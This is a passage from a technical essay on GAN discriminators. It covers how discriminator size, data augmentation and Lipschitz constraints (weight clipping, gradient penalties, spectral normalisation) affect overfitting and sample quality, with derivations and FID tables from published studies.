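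Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) make a similar argument in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They prove that a network with one hidden layer and on the order of $d$ weights per image can separate any finite sets of real and generated images that have no image in common. They regard convincing generated images as mislabelled examples that the discriminator overfits to. In their two-dimensional test, a discriminator with two hidden layers of 64 units overfitted samples from two Gaussians, even when they gave it a larger sample.

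The weight count can even rank networks in the wrong order. Brock and colleagues also built BigGAN-deep, whose networks have four times as many layers as the original BigGAN's but are narrower inside each block. Its discriminator is smaller, with 34.6 million weights, yet the model reached a better FID on ImageNet, 5.7 against 8.7. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of restricting the discriminator, because the generator shrank too and depth changes which functions a network can express.

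### What happens when images are scarce

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) studied overfitting in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* by training StyleGAN2, a GAN known for its realistic faces, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. FID improved in the same way at first for every subset size, then began to worsen, sooner when there were fewer photographs.

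The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart. FID began to worsen at about the time the scores stopped overlapping. Meanwhile, the discriminator's accuracy on held-out photographs fell, and their scores became increasingly like those of generated images.

Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two measures of overfitting, where $D$ is the discriminator's raw output:

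$$r_v=\frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{train}]-\mathbb{E}[D_{validation}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{train}]-\mathbb{E}[D_{generated}]},\qquad r_t=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(D_{train})]$$

Both measures, $r_v$ and $r_t$, are 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when it is complete. $r_v$ reaches 1 when held-out photographs score the same as generated images on average. $r_t$ needs no held-out photographs, because it depends only on the share of training photographs that get a positive score. BigGAN's discriminator gave 98% of them a positive score, so its $r_t$ was 0.96.

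Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation, applies random distortions to all images the discriminator receives, real and generated, while training both networks. Each distortion, such as a rotation or a colour shift, occurs with probability $p$. After every four batches, the algorithm raises $p$ if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below 0.6, the value at which 80% of training photographs get a positive score.

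The distortions must not lead the generator to produce distorted images. If every image is turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, the discriminator can't tell whether the photographs were originally upright or upside down, so the generator may produce either. If this random rotation is applied only 80% of the time, 40% of upright photographs stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other positions. A generator can match those proportions only by producing upright images. Karras and colleagues found that the images always had the right orientation as long as the probability $p$ of applying the rotation stayed below about 0.85.

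The table gives FID for StyleGAN2 trained from scratch.

| Data set | Training images | FID without augmentation | FID with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| Breast tissue under the microscope | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Cats | about 5,000 | 5.13 | 3.55 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 3.48 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 8.32 | 5.33 |

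FID is biased when there are few real images, so Karras and colleagues also report a kernel distance without that bias. The kernel distance improved on all five of the smaller data sets, and by a factor of about 15 on the museum faces.

These results give the explanation some support. Samples are worse when the discriminator has memorised its data and better when it generalises, as the second premise implies. But the benefit depends on how much data there is. With the full face collection, doubled to 140,000 images by mirroring, every type of augmentation made FID worse. If hampering the discriminator were good in itself, it should have helped there too.

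Augmentation also affects the generator's target differently from a limit on size. A small network may be unable to distinguish the real distribution from many others, as in Farnia and Tse's analysis, where the target is a whole set of distributions. Augmentation prevents the discriminator from recognising individual training photographs, but distortions that meet the condition above leave the target unchanged, because the distorted distributions match only if the original ones do.

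*Deceive D* (2021) limits the discriminator's confidence more directly, by presenting some generated images to it as real. If a share $\alpha$ of the supposedly real images are generated, the ideal discriminator's output at a generated image with no real ones nearby is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ instead of 0, or about 0.17 when $\alpha=0.2$, so a discriminator of any size can't gain by being completely certain.

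### Shrinking and enlarging the discriminator

Karras and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by reducing the number of channels in every layer of the discriminator by a common factor. This generally made FID worse and did not prevent overfitting. Brock and colleagues had reasoned that a smaller discriminator, or one with randomly disabled units, would memorise less, but both changes degraded training.

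Larger networks usually gave better results, though BigGAN needed enough data to benefit. Making both of its networks 50% wider roughly doubled the number of weights and lowered FID on ImageNet from 12.39 to 9.54. However, training collapsed earlier, after about 295,000 steps instead of 732,000, and widening the networks further brought no gain.

Making the networks even larger did improve FID on a 292-million-photograph subset of JFT-300M, a private Google collection. As the two networks together grew from 99 million to 208 million and then 356 million weights, FID fell from 23.48 to 18.84 and then 13.75. These scores were computed with a different classifier, so they are not comparable with those for ImageNet. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps.

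Of the datasets BigGAN was trained on, JFT-300M is the one its discriminator is most likely to have been too small to memorise. Even the largest version had only 1.2 weights per photograph, counting both networks. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimates that training went through the photographs fewer than five times, which also makes memorisation unlikely. Brock and colleagues did not report the discriminator's held-out accuracy on JFT-300M. Still, if size did limit this discriminator, larger versions went along with better samples.

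BigGAN's networks are convolutional, while the newest GANs use transformers and are several times larger. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) trains GANs of four sizes on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The generator and discriminator both work on a compressed version of each image, a 32 by 32 grid. The table gives FID after 50,000 steps (20 passes through the data).

| Model | Discriminator weights | Generator weights | FID |
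|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 39 million | 29 million | 15.24 |
| GAT-B | 105 million | 117 million | 9.53 |
| GAT-L | 323 million | 409 million | 4.60 |
| GAT-XL | 468 million | 602 million | 4.02 |

After 60 passes, the largest model reached an FID of 2.18, slightly better than the 2.27 of a diffusion transformer of similar size that needs 250 steps per image. Both networks grow from row to row of the table, so Hyun and colleagues also enlarged each one alone to separate their effects. FID improved in both cases, but more with a larger discriminator. They conclude that the discriminator is the bottleneck, since the generator learns only through it.

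Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same trend with a different method in *Adversarial Flow Models*. They added a loss that penalises the generator for moving its random input further than necessary, and without this loss the transformers failed to train. The generator and discriminator are always the same size. As the models grew from 130 million to 673 million weights, FID fell from 6.07 to 3.98.

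Their results also suggest that the discriminator is not always the bottleneck. They deepened the generator without adding weights, by passing the signal through its layers two or four times, and left the discriminator unchanged. With additional guidance from a classifier, FID improved from 2.38 at the ordinary depth to 2.08 at twice the depth and 1.94 at four times.

### Learning rates as a confounder

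Changing a network's width also changes how fast it learns, which can make size look harmful when it isn't. Hyun and colleagues explain this with a single layer that computes a score $w\cdot x$ from $C$ inputs, each with a typical size of 1. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g x$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The score of the same image then changes by

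$$-\eta g\,\|x\|^2 \approx -\eta g\, C$$

At the same learning rate, a layer twice as wide changes its output twice as much per step, so Hyun and colleagues lower the learning rate in proportion to the width. When they trained GAT-B with the learning rate of GAT-S, which is half as wide, it diverged, and its FID on 5,000 images was 56.72, compared with 15.61 at the lower rate.

Enlarging the networks without changing the learning rate would have suggested the wrong cause. Shrinking a discriminator can mislead in the same way, since a narrower network may do worse partly because it learns more slowly. Halving the learning rate of GAT-S worsened its FID from 22.08 to 26.41. The experiments with smaller discriminators are therefore weaker evidence than the experiments that enlarged the transformer GANs, which adjusted the learning rate for width.

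The best size may also depend on the generator. Liepelt and Baglio (2026), in *Exponential capacity scaling of classical GANs*, trained discriminators against simulated quantum circuits that generated compressed satellite images. The discriminator size that gave stable training and a low FID grew exponentially with the number of parameters in the circuit. These networks are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that a discriminator can be too small for its generator, and it gives no sign that one fixed limit suits every GAN.

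### Whether a memorising discriminator is still restricted

A defender of the fourth premise can reply that a discriminator can memorise the training photographs and still be restricted. The generator's updates depend on the discriminator's slope at newly generated images, and a network that can fit every photograph may still be unable to behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

Brock and colleagues froze a discriminator shortly before a collapse and continued to train the generator. The discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, soon rose above 300. So even a discriminator that had memorised ImageNet gave very high scores to some images that were not photographs, and the generator quickly learned to produce them. When they froze the generator instead, the discriminator slowly reduced its loss towards zero on both real and generated images. It had enough capacity to beat a fixed generator, but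 that did not make it able to beat later versions of the generator.

The held-out accuracy is also puzzling. The LessWrong post says it was expected to be near 0%, since a discriminator that had only memorised the photographs should reject everything else. It was about 50%, which the post says seemed to mean that the discriminator's scores outside its training data were close to meaningless. That makes it hard to understand how the generator could learn from them.

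A toy case suggests that a discriminator can fail completely on new photographs and still have a useful gradient at generated images. Suppose the training photographs are the points 0 and 1 on a line, the held-out photograph is 0.5, and the generator currently produces 1.6. Let the discriminator's score be 0.2 minus the distance to the nearest training point. The score is 0.2 at both training points and −0.3 at the held-out one, so the discriminator rejects a real photograph. But at 1.6 the score increases towards 1, so its gradient points the generator towards the real photographs.

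The same score would also draw the generator towards copies of the training data, and Thanh-Tung and colleagues blame overfitted discriminators of this kind for mode collapse. Yet Brock and colleagues found that the training photographs most similar to BigGAN's samples were visibly different from them. One commenter on the LessWrong post conjectures that the discriminator keeps pushing the generator away from each photograph as it gets close, and that the generator, which is biased towards simple functions, learns general features in the process, but nobody in the discussion offers a test of this.

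A network's size does not determine which kind of score it learns. The useful score in the toy case needs only a few neurons, and so does a score that spikes narrowly at each training point and is flat everywhere else. Both separate the training data perfectly. Which one the network learns depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the number of training steps and any limit on the slope.

In this reply, "restricted" therefore no longer refers to representational capacity, so the second premise no longer supports the reply. The theorem of Arora and colleagues covers every function a network can express. To extend it to a discriminator that memorises, one would need a similar result for the much smaller set of functions that training reaches.

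Current practice supports the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues still augment the images or, when progress stalls, replace the discriminator with an earlier version of itself, which undoes some of its training without changing its size. Like Hyun and colleagues, they also penalise the discriminator's slope at real and generated images. Both groups' discriminators have hundreds of millions of weights, but the penalty limits how they can use those weights to separate the data.

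## How clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation restrict the discriminator

A network with hundreds of millions of weights can still satisfy a Lipschitz constraint, so the fourth premise is more likely to hold if "restricted" means a limit on slope. But none of the usual methods (weight clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation) gives exactly the set of 1-Lipschitz functions that Wasserstein GAN theory assumes.

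### Weight clipping

After each discriminator update, Arjovsky and colleagues reset every weight outside the range from $-c$ to $c$ to the nearer end of the range:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(w,-c,c), \qquad c = 0.01$$

This limits the slope because of how layers work. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then usually applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and never widens the difference between two inputs. A matrix with $I$ rows and $J$ columns and no entry larger than $c$ stretches its input by at most $c\sqrt{IJ}$. The factors of successive layers multiply, and *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) derives the resulting bound for a network with $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of widths $d_1,\dots,d_L$:

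$$K \le c^{L+1}\sqrt{d}\;d_1 d_2\cdots d_L$$

For a discriminator with two inputs and three hidden layers of 512 units, the bound on the slope is 1.9 when $c=0.01$, about 19,000 when $c=0.1$ and 0.00019 when $c=0.001$. Changing $c$ by a factor of 10 therefore changes the bound by a factor of 10,000. The bound also depends on the architecture.

Clipping also favours simple functions. A layer reaches the factor $c\sqrt{IJ}$ only if all its weights are at $\pm c$ and its matrix has rank 1, so that it passes on a single weighted sum of its inputs. A clipped discriminator that maximises its slope must therefore use fewer features. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* makes this criticism of clipping and of several other ways of normalising weights.

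In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani and colleagues tested weight clipping on several toy data sets. They used the real data plus Gaussian noise as a fixed generator and trained clipped discriminators to optimality. The ideal discriminator has slope 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data, but the clipped ones learned very simple approximations to it that missed the finer structure of the data. Training also pushed their weights towards the two ends of the clipping range.

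In a second test, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 12-layer ReLU networks on a spiral-shaped data set with the clipping threshold $c$ set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For each value, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially on its way back through the layers. To see roughly why, suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, weights of $\pm c$ with random signs, and half of its ReLU units switched off. The length of the gradient is multiplied by about $c\sqrt{256}=16c$ as it passes back through the layer, so it would stay steady only for $c$ near $1/16$. Over 12 such layers, the gradient grows about 280-fold for $c=0.1$ and shrinks by a factor of about 3.5 billion for $c=0.01$.

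Other weight constraints that Gulrajani and colleagues tried, such as weight normalisation and weight decay, caused similar problems. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using averages over the batch, helped somewhat, but very deep discriminators still often failed to converge. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", but kept it because it was simple and already worked well.

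### The one-centred gradient penalty

As a replacement, Gulrajani and colleagues left the weights alone and added a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{real}}[D(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = 10$$

The penalty is one-centred because it is 0 only where the slope is 1. To choose each point $\hat x$, the algorithm draws a real image $x$, a generated image $G(z)$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, then computes $\hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)G(z)$, which lies on the straight line between the two images.

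Gulrajani and colleagues chose these lines because the ideal discriminator has slope 1 along the line between a generated image and the real image that optimal transport pairs with it. But the algorithm pairs images at random, so the penalty can be stricter than the theory requires. Suppose the real data are at 0 and 10 and the generated data at 1 and 9. Optimal transport moves 1 to 0 and 9 to 10, so a discriminator that is flat between 1 and 9 can be ideal. The penalty discourages this because random pairs such as 1 and 10 place points in the flat stretch. It favours $|x-5|$, which is also ideal. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, argue for a weaker penalty that enforces only the Lipschitz constraint. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided penalty, which also penalises slopes below 1, slightly better in early runs, but had not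 investigated this fully.

The gradient penalty enforces its constraint at best near the sampled points. A finite training run can't check the slope everywhere, and *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that large parts of the space go unchecked. The checked region also moves as the generator changes. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* attributes instability to this dependence on the generator and reports that a high learning rate can disrupt training with the penalty.

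Even at the sampled points, the discriminator can exceed the limit if the gain is worth the penalty. With one real point at 0 and one generated point at $t$, a straight-line discriminator $D(x)=-ax$ has the loss $-at+\lambda(a-1)^2$, which is smallest at

$$a = 1+\frac{t}{2\lambda}$$

For $\lambda=10$ the slope is 1.05 at $t=1$ and 1.5 at $t=10$. At $t=10$ the discriminator's best objective value is 12.5, whereas $W_1$ is 10. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (Milne, 2021) shows that, in general, the penalised objective computes the cost of a different transport problem, in which moving mass costs more where the routes are crowded. The discriminator's gradient then depends on both the direction of flow and how much mass flows through a point, whereas the gradient for $W_1$ gives only the direction.

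### The zero-centred penalties R1 and R2

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proposed two simpler penalties. R1 applies to real images and R2 to generated ones:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{real}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{gen}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

Any nonzero slope at the data is now penalised, so these penalties shrink the gradient there instead of fixing its length at 1. In the two-point case, the straight-line discriminator's loss with either penalty is $-at+\gamma a^2/2$, which is smallest at slope $a=t/\gamma$. The table compares the slopes.

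| Distance $t$ between the points | Hard limit of 1 | One-centred penalty, $\lambda=10$ | R1 or R2, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |

With the one-centred penalty, the gradient the generator receives stays nearly as large as the generator approaches the data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) gives this as the reason such training fails to converge, since the penalty still encourages the discriminator to have a nonzero slope when the generator is already perfect. With R1 or R2, the gradient shrinks as the generator gets closer to the data.

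R1 and R2 set no limit $K$ on the discriminator's slope. They penalise the slope only at the images themselves, so a discriminator can avoid both penalties by being flat in a tiny neighbourhood of every image and rising steeply in between. The penalties therefore do not fix the problem that the first premise describes in an unrestricted discriminator, and they work only because real networks do not readily learn such functions. The one-centred penalty also constrains the slope between images, so a discriminator cannot avoid it in this way.

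Thanh-Tung and colleagues instead apply a zero-centred penalty at points between real and generated images. For a given rise in score along a line, the average squared slope is smallest when the slope is constant, so this penalty spreads the rise evenly. The resulting slope can be above 1 in some regions and below 1 in others.

### Spectral normalisation

Before each use of a weight matrix $W$, spectral normalisation divides it by its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Computing $\sigma(W)$ exactly would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues, who proposed the method, estimate it by power iteration. Each round multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. One round per training step is enough.

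The limit on $K$ follows in two steps. If one function changes its output by at most $K_1$ per unit of input and a second by at most $K_2$, applying one after the other changes the output by at most $K_1K_2$. A matrix layer has $K=\sigma(W)$, and ReLU has $K=1$, so for a network with $n$ weight matrices

$$K \le \sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_n) = 1$$

Unlike a gradient penalty, spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope at every possible input. It also avoids the conflict that clipping creates between having a steep slope and using many features. It limits only the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input, so the layer can pass on many features at full strength.

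For convolutional layers the limit of 1 is not exact, because Miyato and colleagues flatten the filters into a matrix and normalise that. For example, a 3 by 3 filter with all nine weights equal to 1/3 has norm 1 when flattened, but it triples the brightness of a uniform image because it adds up nine equal values, each times 1/3. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2020) reports that stricter versions perform poorly without tuning, while the popular flattened version needs none.

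A network's Lipschitz constant is usually well below the product bound. It reaches the bound only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer stretches one direction by 1 and all others by 0.1, and the second layer responds only to one of the weak directions. The bound is 1, but the network's true constant is 0.1. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) estimates that if each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, each activation layer reduces the constant by a factor of about $\pi$, so four of them would reduce it almost a hundredfold.

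Limiting each layer separately tends to restrict deeper networks more. *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) proves that when every layer has a Lipschitz limit of 1, adding a layer can never raise the network's Lipschitz constant and usually lowers it, so the paper normalises the gradient of the whole network. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) keeps the limit on each layer but uses convolutions that preserve the gradient's length.

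### Functions that spectral normalisation excludes

ReLU units further limit the functions the discriminator can represent. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if every weight matrix has norm at most 1, a ReLU network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere must be linear. The gradient at an image is the product of the weight matrices, except that each unit that is off at that image removes its part. No step in this product can lengthen the gradient, so its length is 1 only if no step shortens it, which requires every contributing unit to be on. Wherever the length is 1, the gradient is therefore the product of the same complete matrices and points in the same direction.

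The function $|x|$ has slope 1 everywhere except at 0 and is not linear, so no such network can compute it. The obvious ReLU construction shows where the slope goes:

$$|x| = \max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$$

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights 1 and 1, and each has norm $\sqrt2$. The product of the norms is 2, although the function, $|x|$, has $K=1$. Normalising both layers gives $\tfrac12|x|$.

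In the earlier toy case, with the real data at ±1 and every generated sample at 0, $|x|$ gives the full score gap of 1. A two-layer ReLU network with both norms at most 1 can reach a gap of at most ½, whatever its width. Each unit with input weight $w$ and output weight $v$ contributes at most $\tfrac12|vw|$, and the norm limits keep the sum of $|vw|$ over all units to at most 1. The network can still detect the collapse, but it underestimates the distance by at least half.

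*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves, using a different measure of the layers, that no ReLU network of any depth can compute $|x|$ with a product bound below 2. Networks without a constraint can compute it. *ExLipBaB* (2026) reports ReLU networks that learned $|x|$ reasonably well from 20 random starts. Their true Lipschitz constant was very close to 1 for most starts, but the layer-by-layer bound overestimated it by almost 200% on average.

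Liu and Qiu (2018), in *Lipschitz Constrained GANs via Boundedness and Continuity*, apply the same reasoning to GANs. The ideal Wasserstein discriminator has slope 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data, so they conclude that a spectrally normalised discriminator cannot match it. This is slightly too strong, because spectral normalisation allows a linear discriminator, which is ideal whenever optimal transport moves every generated image in the same direction, as it does with one real and one generated image. That is implausible for photographs. The result applies only to the Wasserstein loss, and Miyato and colleagues mostly used spectral normalisation with other losses.

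Liu and Qiu also repeated the toy tests of Gulrajani and colleagues, with three hidden layers of 512 units. Discriminators with either spectral normalisation or the gradient penalty learned overly simple functions, which contradicts the original result for the penalty. Value plots on toy data seem to depend on details of the set-up, so they are weaker evidence than the theorem.

Anil and colleagues tested how well networks estimate $W_1$ on problems where its true value is 1 and the ideal discriminator is a cone. In 128 dimensions, ReLU networks with limited norms gave estimates of 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. In 512 dimensions, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49. Anil and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that sorts the numbers in a layer instead of setting the negative ones to zero, so the gradient keeps its length. Networks that sorted whole layers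 gave an estimate of 1.00 in every case.

The gap is as large for GANs. Anil and colleagues froze a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and trained separate three-layer discriminators to estimate $W_1$ between its images and the training images. A discriminator with slope at most 1 cannot overestimate $W_1$, so a higher estimate is closer to the true value. A ReLU network with spectral normalisation gave an estimate of 1.12, while the best GroupSort network, whose weight matrices preserve length, gave 2.23.

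Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region under one way of limiting the weights, but they leave the question open for limits on the spectral norm. ReLU does not by itself prevent a network from having this property. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves it for a ReLU design in which each block as a whole, rather than each matrix inside it, must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

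### Changing K changes the scale

It might seem that a discriminator with too little slope needs only a larger $K$. For ReLU networks with spectral normalisation, though, a larger $K$ provides no new shapes. Take a two-layer network

$$f(x) = W_2\,\max(W_1x+b_1,\,0)+b_2$$

and multiply both weight matrices by $k$, which multiplies both norms by $k$. Spectral normalisation does not limit the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, so they can change to $kb_1$ and $k^2b_2$. Since $\max(kz,0)=k\max(z,0)$ for positive $k$, the new network computes

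$$kW_2\,\max(kW_1x+kb_1,\,0)+k^2b_2 = k^2 f(x)$$

Dividing by $k$ reverses the step, so every function the network can compute at norm $k$ is $k^2$ times a function it can compute at norm 1. With $n$ layers, the step multiplies the bias of layer $j$ by $k^j$ and the output by $k^n$.

For example, let $W_1$ have entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, let both entries of $W_2$ be $1/\sqrt2$, and choose biases that put the kink at 0.3. The network computes $\tfrac12|x-0.3|$. Doubling both weight matrices and the first-layer biases gives $2|x-0.3|$, which is four times as steep with the same kink. Doubling only the weights would move the kink to 0.15, so the argument requires free biases.

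The argument explains why Anil and colleagues saw limited ReLU networks distort the function's shape to gain slope when the ideal discriminator consists of three cones. Raising the limit does not help, because the ideal discriminators for different values of $K$ are also multiples of one another.

Qin, Mitra and Wonka, in *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?*, vary $K$ in this way, multiplying each normalised matrix by a factor $k$ between 0.25 and 5. They approximate $K$ as $k^n$ for $n$ layers, so $K$ for a five-layer discriminator ranges from about 0.001 to about 3,000. For the gradient penalty, they replace the target slope of 1 with $k$. Discriminators can exceed this target, so they can relate it to $K$ only qualitatively. With the Wasserstein loss, writing the discriminator as $k$ times another function shows that a target of $k$ is equivalent to a target of 1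 with both the output and the penalty weight $\lambda$ multiplied by $k$.

A change of scale can still matter, because most losses are curved. Qin and colleagues prove that on images of $m$ by $n$ pixels with values between −1 and 1, the scores span at most $K\sqrt{12mn}$, which is $K$ times the distance from a black image to a white one. For CIFAR-10 this is about $111K$. On face photographs with the non-saturating loss, the scores ranged from −8.1 to 126.5 for $k=5$, and the slope of the generator's loss varied from −1 to 0. For $k=0.25$, the scores stayed within 0.006 of 0 and the slope stayed between −0.502 and −0.498, so the loss was almost a straight line, like the Wasserstein loss. Varying $K$ therefore also changes the effective loss, which may explain some of $K$'s effect on samples.

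Training can also find different functions in two sets that contain the same shapes. Qin and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimiser that gives every parameter steps of roughly similar size regardless of gradient size. The direction of each weight matrix can then change at about the same pace for any $k$. But the biases of layer $j$ have to move $k^j$ times as far to put a kink in the same place, so after a fixed number of steps a discriminator with a large $k$ may not have reached some of the shapes it could express.

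## What happens to sample quality when the Lipschitz constraint is varied

If GANs produce good samples because their discriminators are smooth, sample quality should depend on how tight the Lipschitz constraint is, whatever loss the networks use. *Generalization of GANs and overparameterized models under Lipschitz continuity* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It bounds how much a loss can differ between a finite sample and the full distribution, and the bound gets tighter as the loss changes more slowly with its input. The paper uses this result to explain why Lipschitz constraints have worked so well for GANs. However, according to the paper, a discriminator with a very low Lipschitz limit $K$ may be too flat to fit the data. Quality should then be best at some intermediate $K$.

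For the Wasserstein loss, the theory predicts that $K$ should not matter, since raising it only rescales the distance.

### Five losses and seven limits

Qin and colleagues varied the Lipschitz limit and the loss together. They gave $k$, the factor on each spectrally normalised weight matrix, seven values from 0.2 to 50, and they tested five losses. Three were standard: the non-saturating loss, the Wasserstein loss and the least-squares loss, which penalises the squared difference between a score and a target value. The other two replace the usual formula with a cosine or an exponential. Nobody had derived these from a distance between distributions, and they were included to test whether the form of the loss matters.

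The networks were ordinary convolutional ones, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and 64 by 64 face photographs from CelebA. Each run lasted 100,000 iterations with one discriminator step per generator step. The table gives FID for some of the settings.

| Images | Loss | $k=0.2$ | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Non-saturating | 5.41 | 3.90 | 144.28 | 155.41 |
| Digits | Wasserstein | 6.35 | 4.70 | 3.58 | 3.71 |
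| CIFAR-10 | Non-saturating | 29.23 | 15.81 | 41.04 | 48.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wasserstein | 29.20 | 21.75 | 21.63 | 23.36 |
| Faces | Non-saturating | 18.59 | 6.11 | 18.95 | 184.06 |
| Faces | Least-squares | 20.34 | 5.69 | 12.40 | 399.39 |
| Faces | Cosine | 20.59 | 5.20 | 356.70 | 256.44 |
| Faces | Exponential | 18.23 | 5.88 | 328.94 | 328.94 |
| Faces | Wasserstein | 23.26 | 9.41 | 9.03 | 7.82 |

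At $k=1$ every loss works, and the cosine loss gives the best faces. At larger $k$, the four curved losses get much worse or fail completely, while the Wasserstein loss gives nearly the same quality. Qin and colleagues estimate that the Lipschitz limit $K$ is about 6.25 million at $k=50$, so the Wasserstein GAN kept working under a very large change in the limit. How much sample quality depends on a tight constraint therefore varies with the loss.

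Below $k=1$ all five losses, including the Wasserstein loss, produce worse samples, which fits the idea that an overly flat discriminator cannot fit the data. Qin and colleagues attribute the decline to their optimiser instead. RMSProp divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. When $k$ is small, the gradients are tiny, so the constant dominates the divisor and the weights barely move. On this account, the discriminator at $k=0.2$ is limited by poor training rather than by its flatness.

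### A limit on slope keeps the loss straight

They attribute the failures at large $k$ to how the loss weights generated images. A tight limit keeps the scores so close together that the loss is almost a straight line, so every generated image gets nearly the same weight. With a large $k$, the scores spread out and the weights differ. At $k=5$ on faces, the slope of one term of the least-squares loss ranged from about −5 to 24.

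Qin and colleagues conjecture that loosening the constraint harms sample quality because a network gives some real images higher scores than others for no good reason. A curved loss turns these arbitrary differences into unequal gradients. They found mode collapse with losses whose slope is bounded, such as the non-saturating loss, and training crashes with losses whose slope is unbounded, such as the least-squares loss. The Wasserstein loss avoids these problems because it is linear at any scale.

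The account also explains a small disadvantage of the Wasserstein loss at $k \le 1$. Adding the same constant to every score leaves that loss unchanged, so average scores of 100.5 for real images and 99.5 for generated ones are as good as 0.5 and −0.5. The scores can therefore drift, and Qin and colleagues saw this early in training. The non-saturating discriminator loss prevents the drift because it has its minimum at a fixed score, so on this view the best loss is slightly curved.

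To separate the loss from the limit on slope, they rescaled the loss by a constant $\alpha$:

$$L_\alpha(\omega) = \frac{L(\alpha\,\omega)}{\alpha}$$

where $\omega$ is a score. A small $\alpha$ shrinks the scores before they enter the loss, so that only a short and nearly straight piece of the curve is in use, and the division by $\alpha$ restores the size of the gradients. On faces with $k=50$, the non-saturating loss had given an FID of 184.06. With $\alpha=10^{-9}$ it gave 7.05, close to the 6.11 at $k=1$. With $\alpha=10^{-25}$ all the losses became practically the same straight line, and their FIDs on faces lay between 7.82 and 8.51.

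The reverse experiment, on digits, kept $k=1$ and used a large $\alpha$ to spread the scores over the curved part of the loss. At $\alpha=1{,}000$ the non-saturating GAN's FID was 148.97, against 3.90 without the rescaling, even though the usual limit on the discriminator's slope was in force throughout the run.

### What the sweep varies

The scaling argument for spectrally normalised ReLU networks predicts much of this. With four layers, which is the number behind the figure of 6.25 million, every function the discriminator can compute at norm $k$ is $k^4$ times a function $f$ that it can compute at norm 1. The rescaled loss is then

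$$\frac{L(\alpha k^4 f)}{\alpha} = k^4\cdot\frac{L(s f)}{s},\qquad s=\alpha k^4$$

The factor $k^4$ scales all the gradients equally, and RMSProp largely cancels such scaling. The rest of the gradient depends on $k$ and $\alpha$ only through their combination $s$, which measures how much of the loss function's curve the scores can reach. So two runs with similar $s$ should produce similar samples, even if their limits on slope differ by a factor of millions. This can be tested with the published FIDs for the non-saturating loss on faces.

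| $k$ | $\alpha$ | $s=\alpha k^4$ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.004 | 12.71 |
| 50 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.006 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.11 |
| 50 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.6 | 7.84 |
| 5 | 1 | 625 | 18.95 |
| 50 | $10^{-5}$ | 63 | 18.51 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 17.04 |
| 50 | $10^{-3}$ | 6,250 | 18.41 |
| 50 | 1 | 6,250,000 | 184.06 |

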